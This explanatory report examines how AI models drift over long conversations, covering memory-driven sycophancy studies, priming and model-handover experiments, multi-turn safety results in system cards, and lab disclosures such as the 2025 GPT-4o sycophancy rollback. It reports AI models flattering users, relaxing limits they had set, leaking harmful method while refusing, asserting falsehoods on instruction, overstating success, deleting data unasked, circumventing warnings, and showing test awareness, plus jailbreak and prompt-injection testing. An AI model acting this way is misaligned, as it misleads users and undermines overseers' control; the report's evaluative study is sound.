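Memory doesn't account for every failure, though. Five models answered the sycophancy questions with no memories and still failed about 30% of them on average. The judge could still see the memory list, so it may have marked some answers as agreeing with a belief the model was never given. In a sample of 50 sycophancy answers, the judge and a human agreed 78% of the time on whether an answer failed. The judge ranked models much as people did, so the table's ranking is more reliable than its exact percentages.

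The researchers placed 150 of the questions at the end of chats with three to five user messages, all much shorter than Ana's evening conversation. Some chats led naturally to the question, and others had been about something else. Failure rates for leakage and sycophancy on the last turn were broadly similar to those for a lone question, though they rose for some models and fell for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98% of the sycophancy items on their own, 98% after a natural lead-in and 100% after a change of subject. Models were worse at using helpful memories during a conversation. GPT-5.2 failed to use them properly in 26% of lone questions and 46% of those with a natural lead-in.

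Filtering the memories reduces the harm but can also keep the model from using helpful ones. When the software supplied only memories whose wording closely matched the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14% at the strictest setting, and leakage disappeared. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another model select the memories cut leakage from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy almost unchanged. A good system also needs to do more than use or drop a memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can also limit a memory's influence or update the memory.

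### Histories from real users

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used memories from ordinary conversations, whereas PersistBench's are invented and chosen to cause trouble. For two weeks, 38 US college students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini, about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any wrongdoing by that person.

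With no history, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then supplied either the student's full chat history or a short memory profile compiled from it. The profile raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full history added only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the rate by 25 points, while the profile had no significant effect. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1.

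The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so the configuration changed along with the history. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. They also had to compile the profiles themselves, because the API doesn't expose the memory features of commercial chatbots. So their result shows what a plausible memory feature can do, but the one in Ana's app may behave differently.

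GPT-5.1's steadiness and GPT-5.2's 59% failure rate on PersistBench don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. PersistBench supplies a belief that bears on the question and gives the model three chances to fail, while the students' histories mostly had nothing to do with the conflicts. A lab could truthfully report either result, and a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea.

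The students also rated how closely political explanations matched their own views. Having the history in the context made no significant difference by itself. Explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. A model needs some idea of a user's politics to slant an explanation toward them, though it can flatter her without knowing much about her.

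Results from newer studies are mixed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) simulated users who voiced a misconception and found that memory systems produced more sycophancy than giving the model the full old chats. The step that extracts memories from those chats substantially increased sycophancy. This is consistent with the gap between profiles and full histories for three of Jain's models. A possible explanation is that a summary keeps the user's opinion but drops the discussion in which the assistant questioned it.

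*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports more reassuring results for factual questions. Personalization affected emotional validation and deference, but it did not add to the errors that sycophancy already caused on questions with an objective answer. It did more harm when a user's immediate wish conflicted with a long-term goal, because personal details gave the model a reason to favor the wish. For example, if Ana wants an oven she can't afford, the model might use its memory of her stressful month to justify buying it.

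### The influence of the model's own words

Jain and colleagues tested a condition with no personal information, filling the context with unrelated factual and writing conversations. Sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. That is priming, since those conversations had no bearing on whether someone had behaved badly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates priming from the effect of personal information more directly, by varying whether the profile matches the user and whether the earlier conversation is personal or analytical.

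A conversation also contains the model's own replies, and their influence is hard to isolate because people respond to what they read. The replay experiment by Li and colleagues, described in the first section, gets around this by holding the user's messages u fixed and swapping the model's replies a for a neutral filler N. If S is the score of the final answer, the effect of removing the model's words is

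S(u, N) − S(u, a).

Since u is the same in both terms, the wording of the user's messages can't explain the difference. The average gain was small, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the filler turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores for commands to software tools rose by 0.223 on the 0-to-1 scale, while scores for code fell by 0.133, presumably because the model had lost useful drafts.

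Only some of this is priming, because a programmer wants the model to build on its earlier code.

The filler also shortens the context, which might have helped by itself. Li and colleagues checked this on 264 conversations by repeating the filler until it had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short filler, so the shorter context was not the reason.

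When the researchers replaced one reply at a time, an average of 31.5% of the replacements improved the result and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's distance from the final question had almost no bearing on its effect, so Ana couldn't protect herself by checking only the last few messages. When the researchers tested 60 large effects three times each, only 43 kept the same direction throughout, even at a setting meant to minimize randomness.

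### When another model takes over

Sometimes the earlier replies come from a different model. A product may switch models during a chat because of an upgrade, an outage, or a router that sends some requests elsewhere, and the new model then continues a transcript it did not write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured what this does with nine models in every combination. Model A wrote all the replies except the last, and model B wrote the last one. For each conversation e, they compared the score with what B achieved when it had written everything:

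Δ(A→B) = average over e of [s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e)].

One of the two tests consisted of ten questions about a passage, with only the final answer scored. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when it took over from GPT-5-nano than when it had written the whole conversation. GPT-5-nano scored 4.2 points higher when it took over from Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 72 combinations of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant difference; about four would be expected by chance. The passage stayed in the context, so the model taking over could have checked it. Khraishi and colleagues conclude that this model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers when it should return to the text.

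The other test added formatting instructions over three turns, and the effects ranged from about −8 to +13 points. GPT-5-nano gained the 13 points when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the score also depends on how well the early turns went, so some of that gain comes from Claude's strong performance on those turns.

A lab might hope to publish one figure for how well its model copes with another model's transcript. Khraishi and colleagues tried something close to this by fitting

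Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε,

where μ is the overall average, α_A is the influence of the model that wrote the beginning, β_B is the sensitivity of the model that takes over, and ε is what remains. The formula accounted for 70% of the variation on one test and 74% on the other. However, a model's β on one test said little about its β on the other, with a correlation of only about 0.2. A single published figure would therefore mislead anyone who used the model for a different task.

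### One question, three histories

Here is an invented illustration. Ana asks, "Is €3,000 a month too much rent for a bakery that expects €20,000 in monthly sales?"

| What the model has read before the question | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about Ana | Rent would take 15% of your sales. Add up wages, ingredients and loan payments before you decide. |
| A stored note that she once lost her savings in a café | After what happened with the café, I would look for somewhere cheaper. |
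| Its own earlier reply calling the shop's location "perfect" | At 15% of sales, that's a fair price for a perfect location. |

The note about the café could be relevant, because someone without savings can't cover the losses from a bad year. But the second answer leaves out the calculation she needs. In the third, the model treats its own earlier compliment as a fact about the shop. Ana would see only one of these answers, and each sounds reasonable by itself. She might even find the second the most thoughtful, because it mentions her past.

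People can notice such differences when they can compare replies, but in normal use they see only one version. When students in Jain's study saw political explanations written with and without their history side by side, they rated the two differently in 48% of pairs, though some of that would be ordinary variation between replies.

ChatGPT may list the chats, notes or files that contributed to a personalized reply, but OpenAI cautions that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response." The summary of what ChatGPT remembers is also incomplete. A list of personal sources isn't designed to show that the model was repeating a compliment it gave an hour earlier.

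Ana could ask again in a temporary chat, selecting the "Unpersonalized" option before it starts. That removes both the stored memories and the earlier messages, so if the answer changed, she wouldn't know which caused the change. Two replies can also differ by chance.

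## What do system cards report about behavior over many turns?

A lab can test a model in hundreds of multi-turn conversations before releasing it, and recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include results from such tests. Most of the tests involve dangerous requests or users in distress. The results show that a model can do much worse over a conversation than in a single reply. But the cards usually give a single rate for a whole set of conversations, so a reader can't see at which turn the problems start.

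### How Anthropic builds a multi-turn test

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains how it tests behavior over many turns. Its policy experts write a specification for an imaginary user, including the user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays this user in a conversation with the model under test. Anthropic then grades the whole conversation against a rubric for the area of risk being tested.

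The published result is the appropriate response rate:

R = (conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout) / (all conversations).

A conversation fails if it contains even one bad reply. Each risk area has its own rubric, so Anthropic warns against comparing rates across areas.

A new set of tests on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, or 160 conversations in all. The simulated user might ask for help debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy, and only gradually reveal that the aim is to deceive people. Anthropic counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before finishing the job. This set replaces an older one with narrower scenarios, so its scores can't be compared with the influence scores in earlier cards.

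Anthropic ran its conversations both on the API, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, its chat site, with a near-final version of the launch system prompt. Neither setup included the safeguards that run in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the results don't describe the complete product.

### Suicide and self-harm

On single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 99.30% (± 0.34%) of the time on the API and every time on claude.ai. In multi-turn conversations, it behaved appropriately from start to finish 60% (± 14%) of the time on the API and 94% (± 7%) of the time on claude.ai.

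Some of the fall from 99.30% to 60% could be accumulation rather than an effect of the conversation itself, since a longer exchange gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being harmless, a conversation of ten replies would pass with probability 0.993¹⁰, or about 93%. Getting down to 60% would take about 73 such replies, or ten replies that each failed 5% of the time instead of 0.7%. Accumulation at the single-turn rate therefore explains little of the gap unless the test conversations were very long.

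But the two tests also use different material. In the conversations, the simulated user has tactics for steering the model toward a harmful outcome, and a rubric for "appropriate" behavior may be stricter than one for "harmless" answers. The message x, the history h and the behavior b all changed between the tests. It would be cleaner to send the message that came just before a failure in a fresh chat and compare the results.

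The 60% is also a rough figure, with a margin of 46% to 74%, about what 50 conversations would give. On the same test, all on the API, Mythos 5 scored 54%, Fable 5 58%, Sonnet 5 63% and Opus 5 69%. The margins overlap, so these scores don't rank the models reliably, but they suggest that the weakness is common to recent Claude models and not new to Fable 5.1.

The difference between 60% and 94% is easier to interpret because the model was the same and the main change was the system prompt. Before launch, Anthropic added wording that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. The prompt already included an instruction not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes. Anthropic added the new wording in response to problems its reviewers found, so a new set of conversations would be a fairer test of how well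 it works.

That prompt doesn't apply to apps built on the API, so Anthropic encourages their developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. Someone whose bakery is failing may confide in Ana's planning app, even though its maker might not think this advice applies to a business tool.

A rate of 60% doesn't show how bad the other 40% of conversations were. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. Such remarks always appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. The reviewers also saw improvements over Mythos 5, such as the model asking users more often whether they were having suicidal thoughts. Because Anthropic doesn't divide the failures by type or by turn, a clinician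 can't tell whether the typical one was an ill-judged sentence or something much more dangerous.

The consumer system prompt doesn't help in every area. In child safety conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 84% (± 6%) on the API and 100% on claude.ai, compared with 99.90% on single messages. The prompt made no measurable difference in election conversations, where the model scored 90% (± 5%) on the API and 88% (± 6%) on claude.ai, compared with 99.67% on single messages with no system prompt.

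For disordered eating, Anthropic has experts review conversations and describe what they find, but it does not publish a multi-turn rate. The experts reported that the model still tended to calculate calorie figures for users who described restricting their food, usually to try to persuade them to eat more.

### Relaxing a line already drawn

The card's most direct statement about a tendency that appears over an interaction is qualitative. Reviewers who read the transcripts found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" and sometimes helped before it had established what the user intended. Anthropic reports that these patterns were not pervasive and that the claude.ai prompt partly reduces them, but it lists the reliability of the model's safety judgments over long conversations as an area for improvement.

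This resembles the DriftBench result, in which models could recite a constraint and still break it, except that here the model had set the limit itself. It would be useful to know the share of conversations in which the model refused something and later provided it. The transcripts the reviewers read should contain this information.

A model can refuse every request and still give some of the help the user wanted, as one of the election tests shows. The simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model declined each time, but while declining, it described how someone could construct such a list. A grader who only checked for a finished list would have passed the conversation.

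The reviewers also found the model slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist once the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The user asked for the character, so this is not yet persona drift. To show drift, a tester would have to find the extremist's views in the model's later replies to ordinary questions.

When a developer's system prompt asked Mythos 5.1 to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than recent Claude models did, if it judged the harm to be low. Such an instruction changes the configuration c in the definition and can affect the first reply. A developer who gives the assistant a cheerful sales persona may therefore get inaccurate statements even in a short conversation.

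The self-harm and election tests also don't cover a change of model partway through a chat. When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the product can have an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a web page, but ran the self-harm and election conversations without production safeguards. The switching experiments described earlier suggest that changing models could make behavior better or worse.

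Anthropic also relied on the system prompt in earlier releases. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card acknowledges that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and reports that updates to the claude.ai prompt largely fixed the problem. The Opus 5 card again reports that the prompt's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. It also notes that some of Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about reducing harm.

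Anthropic published another system card in November 2026, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review again includes a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness and a test of whether the model guards its goals during training. The percentages above are for Fable 5.1 and may not hold for Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's deliberately hard conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its safety results with Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well, because models had nearly reached the top score on its older tests. The main score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. As in Anthropic's tests, the model runs without its system-level safeguards.

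OpenAI warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Suppose a share w of ordinary conversations are as hard as the test cases. The overall failure rate is then

r = w · r_hard + (1 − w) · r_other,

where r_hard is the failure rate on the hard conversations and r_other the rate on the rest. The benchmark measures only r_hard. If a model failed 20% of the hard cases, but only one conversation in 10,000 was that hard, these failures would add 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate.

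The benchmark can show whether Astra handles difficult conversations better than its predecessor, but estimating how often users run into a failure also requires w and r_other. PersistBench has the same limitation.

OpenAI tests for factual errors in a similar way. It takes conversations in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model, removes identifying details, and checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. This turns user reports into a repeatable test. The results come with the same kind of warning about error rates.

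### When no single message shows the risk

Some of OpenAI's tests concern self-harm and violence in conversations where typically no single message reveals a harmful intention. For example, someone might ask how to write a will several messages after saying that they had given away their dog and that nobody would miss them. A model that read only the question about the will would have no reason for concern.

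In these tests the history should change the answer, and a model fails if the history has too little influence. Drift, priming and most memory side effects are the opposite problem, because they occur when the history has too much influence. A lab that trained a model to pay less attention to earlier turns might reduce flattery but make the model do worse on these tests. A single score for "stability over a conversation" would therefore mislead readers, since the right amount of influence depends on what the history contains.

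OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines signs of risk from several conversations. It reports significant gains for Astra on all the sets. With the safeguard on, something a user wrote in one chat can affect a reply in another, as with a memory feature. This may protect the user, but two people who send the same messages may then get different answers.

### Counting messages or counting conversations

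OpenAI also simulates users in tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Unlike in a fixed transcript, the conversation develops in response to what the model writes. OpenAI says it does this because some problems may appear only over long exchanges. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, and the warning about error rates applies here too. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models covered in an appendix, showed no statistically significant difference from their predecessors.

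OpenAI's scores can't be compared with Anthropic's, even on the same topic, because OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations without a failure. Suppose a model holds 100 conversations of 20 replies each and makes one serious mistake in every conversation. It would score 95% by OpenAI's measure and 0% by Anthropic's. If the same 100 mistakes all fell in five conversations, it would score 95% by both.

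Counting mistakes by conversation is closer to what a user experiences, because one dangerous reply can matter more than nineteen good ones, but the result depends heavily on conversation length. Counting by message reduces that problem but hides whether the mistakes are clustered. Neither measure shows whether mistakes become more common toward the end of a conversation. The lab would have to report the mistake rate at each turn to show that, and it could calculate those rates from the same graded messages.

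For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, OpenAI uses a stricter measure. An automated attacker probes the model over several turns, adjusting its strategy based on the model's answers. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help every time. If each attempt worked independently with probability q, the model's chance of success would be (1 − q)ⁿ, so even a q of 2% would give it only a 36% chance of resisting all of 50 attempts. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used in its training. That is good evidence about resistance to persistent attackers, but it has little bearing on Ana, because she isn't trying to get around the model's safeguards.

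### Rerunning real coding sessions

The figures closest to an everyday rate of misaligned behavior come from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI took 54,218 of their past tasks and kept each preceding conversation unchanged. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for these conversations, while another program simulated the responses of any tools they used. A monitor classified misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

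Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Flags at levels 1 and 2, which cover milder problems such as overstating success, were much more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

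This design holds x and h fixed and changes the model. It is useful because the histories come from real work, including interruptions and half-finished instructions. OpenAI uses the results to compare two models, and it could use the same data to compare short histories with long ones. A difference in flags between short and long histories would not by itself show that length was the cause, since longer sessions may involve harder tasks.

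One reason for caution is that several models wrote the original conversations, so Astra was often continuing work it had not done itself. Another is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. OpenAI also notes that internal coding differs from outside use, so these percentages are not estimates for customers.

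Once the model is in use, OpenAI's ability to see a whole conversation depends on the interface. Its monitor checks Astra's actions in ChatGPT, Codex and one of the APIs. But some API requests carry no lasting label that links them to each other, so the monitor can check them individually but can't assemble them into a conversation. A tendency that shows only across turns would be harder to detect in those requests.

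### Agents with a long list of tasks

On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, agents powered by Astra that run continuously. A dot has its own cloud computer, handles recurring work, and follows up by email, text message or Slack. Its history can include many jobs for the same person.

In one test, a dot receives an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same persistent environment. The dot's permissions often change between tasks without the user saying so, and it must infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of samples with ten. It found no severe violations.

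This is one of the few results in the cards that show how a rate changes as the history grows, but the increase has two possible explanations. If a flag can come from any task in the sequence, more tasks mean more chances to fail. If the risk per task were constant, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed 19.7% is higher, which suggests that the risk per task rises, although OpenAI's discussion gives no margin of error for either rate. If only the final task counts, the greater number of chances can't explain the increase. A rate for each position in the sequence would help separate a rising risk per task from the effect of having more tasks.

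The appendix also suggests that an explicit budget for reasoning, as well as for time, is a partial remedy. When OpenAI gave the agent both, results stayed about the same over seven tasks but improved over twelve.

In a separate test, more time made little difference. OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year and measured how often it tried to get around a warning that should have stopped it. The rate was 17.2% with four minutes and 15.0% with a year. OpenAI cautions that the model used less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, so it may have been less engaged rather than more obedient. The two tests measure different behaviors, but together they are a reason to report the number of tasks separately from the time available, since the term "long-running" could refer to either.

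OpenAI also tested how the dots respond when their permissions change halfway through a task. They responded acceptably in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. In the four failures, it was somewhat unclear what the agent could still do. In Ana's case, telling an agent plainly that it may no longer contact suppliers would probably work better than expecting it to infer from a new budget that the purchase is off.

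OpenAI tested the effect of repeated exposure to hostile content by sending each dot 500 emails, 166 of which contained attacks. OpenAI's scoring detected no unauthorized actions in response to the 16,600 attack emails sent over 100 runs. Manual testers did find weaknesses, but exploiting them typically required considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. The email test is strong evidence against one kind of influence from earlier content, but it doesn't cover priming by innocent material, such as Ana's magazine article.

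### Results between major releases

OpenAI has also used addenda to report on distressed users. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed an update to ChatGPT's default model that October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior.

A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Cutting failures by 65% would leave a rate of 3.5% if it had been 10%, but 0.35% if it had been 1%. An overall reduction also doesn't show whether the improvement is as large at turn 40 as at turn 1. The update could have fixed the opening replies and left the later ones almost unchanged.

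OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests focused on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI has since listed it beside the simulated-user tests in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Outside researchers can run an open benchmark themselves, but can't repeat a test that depends on a lab's private simulated users.

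Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than eleven weeks after Astra's card. At that pace, a careful outside study of one model may come out after many users have moved to the next.

### The conditions behind the results

The table compares only the tests described above. A lab marked "no separate result" may or may not report one elsewhere, and "not examined" doesn't indicate what a lab publishes.

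| Lab | By conversation length | With memory on | After persona instructions | Under priming | Per configuration | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | No separate result | Memory setting not specified | Reviewers' remark on an extremist persona, no rate | No separate result | Yes, API and claude.ai | Yes, margins for most rates |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and appendices | For dots only, with five or ten tasks in between | Tests with safety context; ordinary memory not specified | No separate result | For malicious emails sent to dots | Yes, for some tests | Intervals for one-message jailbreak tests; notes on significance for some others |
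| Google, xAI, Meta, Chinese labs | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

Both labs separate configurations in at least some tests, and the self-harm figures show how much the configuration can matter. The lack of detail about memory is a more serious gap, because stored information changed answers so much in the experiments described earlier. Anthropic's claude.ai results would be more useful if the company specified whether the simulated user had any stored memories. A lab could run the same conversations with no stored memories, with irrelevant ones, and with a record of an earlier crisis.

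In August 2026, Transluce, an outside research group, announced an evaluation of 77 model variants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis, containing over a million messages, or roughly 20 per conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access so it could study how their APIs differ from the apps most people use.

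Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Opus 5 was similarly susceptible to fictional framings, so a test in which the user states the danger plainly could miss this weakness.

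## What do labs disclose outside system cards and after release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several interaction-level tendencies in blog posts, release notes and developer guides, sometimes more plainly than in their system cards. OpenAI's posts usually followed a failure that users or employees had encountered. They seldom included figures for how often the behavior occurred, and someone like Ana would have to know which page to open.

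### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes*, a page on its help site, that the update changed when the model saved memories, improved its problem-solving in technical subjects, and made it "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." But the updated model also flattered users, fueled their anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

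Willison (2025) called OpenAI's short first explanation relatively thin. He quoted OpenAI's admission that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions and too little to how people's dealings with ChatGPT "evolve over time." On May 2, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service outage.

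Before the launch, OpenAI ran the update through fixed test sets, safety checks and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. The update did well on the test sets, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted these results over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

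The A/B test was also a weak check because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had newly rewarded the model in training for replies that got a thumbs-up. OpenAI suspects that this reward favored agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to pass the test. A user who enjoyed a flattering reply would have no reason to complain until the advice went wrong.

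In the same account, OpenAI said it had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It gave no examples or figures. Outside researchers later found large increases with some models and none with others, so the cautious wording was reasonable. But the remark was halfway through a long post about a withdrawn update, where a person deciding whether to switch on memory was unlikely to find it.

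OpenAI had known about sycophancy in language models since at least its 2023 GPT-4 card, but its only warning about this version of GPT-4o was its experts' unease, which is hard to describe in a card. It also reserved system cards for big launches, and this was one of a series of updates to a model already in use. OpenAI therefore published the explanation on its blog, linked to it from a short release note, and mentioned no change to GPT-4o's card.

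### The promise to list known limitations

OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had not actively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. It promised that future announcements of incremental updates to ChatGPT would include "an explanation of known limitations."

Two OpenAI release notes from June 2025 listed limitations, but neither covered how the model behaved over a conversation. The June 7 note announced a more natural voice mode and included a section headed "Known Limitations," which warned of small drops in audio quality and rare unintended sounds that resembled advertisements, gibberish or background music. The June 10 note for the o3-pro model listed product functions that did not work with it, such as image generation.

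The practice then lapsed. No entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from January 1 to August 18, 2026, has a section on known limitations. In five of those entries, OpenAI announced changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models, the kind of update that had gone wrong in 2025. In some, it mentioned a fault while announcing the fix. In March, for instance, it said it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". This information would have been more useful to users before the fix.

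OpenAI had not promised to put the explanations in the release notes specifically, and its system cards for larger launches do discuss limitations. But a regular user would check the release notes to learn about an incremental update, and OpenAI had criticized those notes for saying too little.

An entry from February 2026 is a better model for corrections. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings and, by mistake, at a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful reasoning. On February 4, 25 days later, OpenAI restored Extended and published the dates, the model, the affected setting and the cause. The entry doesn't include an estimate of how much worse the answers were, but a user who got a poor one in January can at least tell whether the change might explain it.

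Other entries show that a conversation can pass from one model to another. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on a newer model. That same month, it made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a router was sending sensitive parts of conversations to different models, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In each case, a model may have to continue from replies it did not write. Khraishi and colleagues found that such a handover could raise or lower scores, but OpenAI has disclosed only the handovers, not whether they change its models' behavior.

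### A warning about long conversations

OpenAI's plainest statement about drift is a blog post from August 26, 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company had planned to publish it after its next major update, but did so sooner because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The post said that OpenAI's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT correctly recommends a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

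OpenAI runs the model, so its warning is strong evidence that the tendency existed. But OpenAI didn't report how many turns it took, how often it happened, or which model had done it, so the warning is poor evidence of the tendency's size. GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default only that month, so much of what OpenAI had "learned over time" presumably came from older models. Readers couldn't tell whether the warning described GPT-5 or the model it replaced.

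OpenAI had already added a related notice to ChatGPT. In an earlier post, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders reach users when a warning would be useful, but they don't mention that the answers may be getting less reliable. If Ana takes a break and returns to the same chat, the model will still read her thirty earlier turns.

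In this case, OpenAI did eventually update the system card. It updated the default model on October 3 and published an addendum to the GPT-5 card on October 27, presenting it as a continuation of work on mental and emotional distress that the original card had described as unfinished. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability for the updated model in longer, more challenging conversations. This is the closest available figure for the problem described in August, but it applies to the repaired model. Without a result for the earlier model on the same conversations, readers can't tell how far the safeguards had degraded.

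### Improvements without a starting rate

The August post also mentioned research on risks that span several conversations. A model may treat a question as harmless if it has no access to signs of distress in an earlier chat. OpenAI reported on this work in May 2026, after promising more detail in a post on community safety.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a solution called safety summaries, in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from its general memory feature.

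OpenAI tested the change on conversations it had designed to be difficult, measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response. It published only the improvements. Still, these put a ceiling on the earlier rates. If s₀ is the safe-response rate before the change and g is the relative improvement, the new rate is

s₁ = s₀(1 + g).

Since s₁ can't exceed 100%, s₀ can't have been higher than 1/(1 + g).

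| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 66.7% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86.2% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 71.9% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 65.8% |

So before the change, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these hard cases in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier success rates must have been lower still. The actual rates could be well below these upper limits. OpenAI says the two results for several conversations came from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, but doesn't name the model behind the other two.

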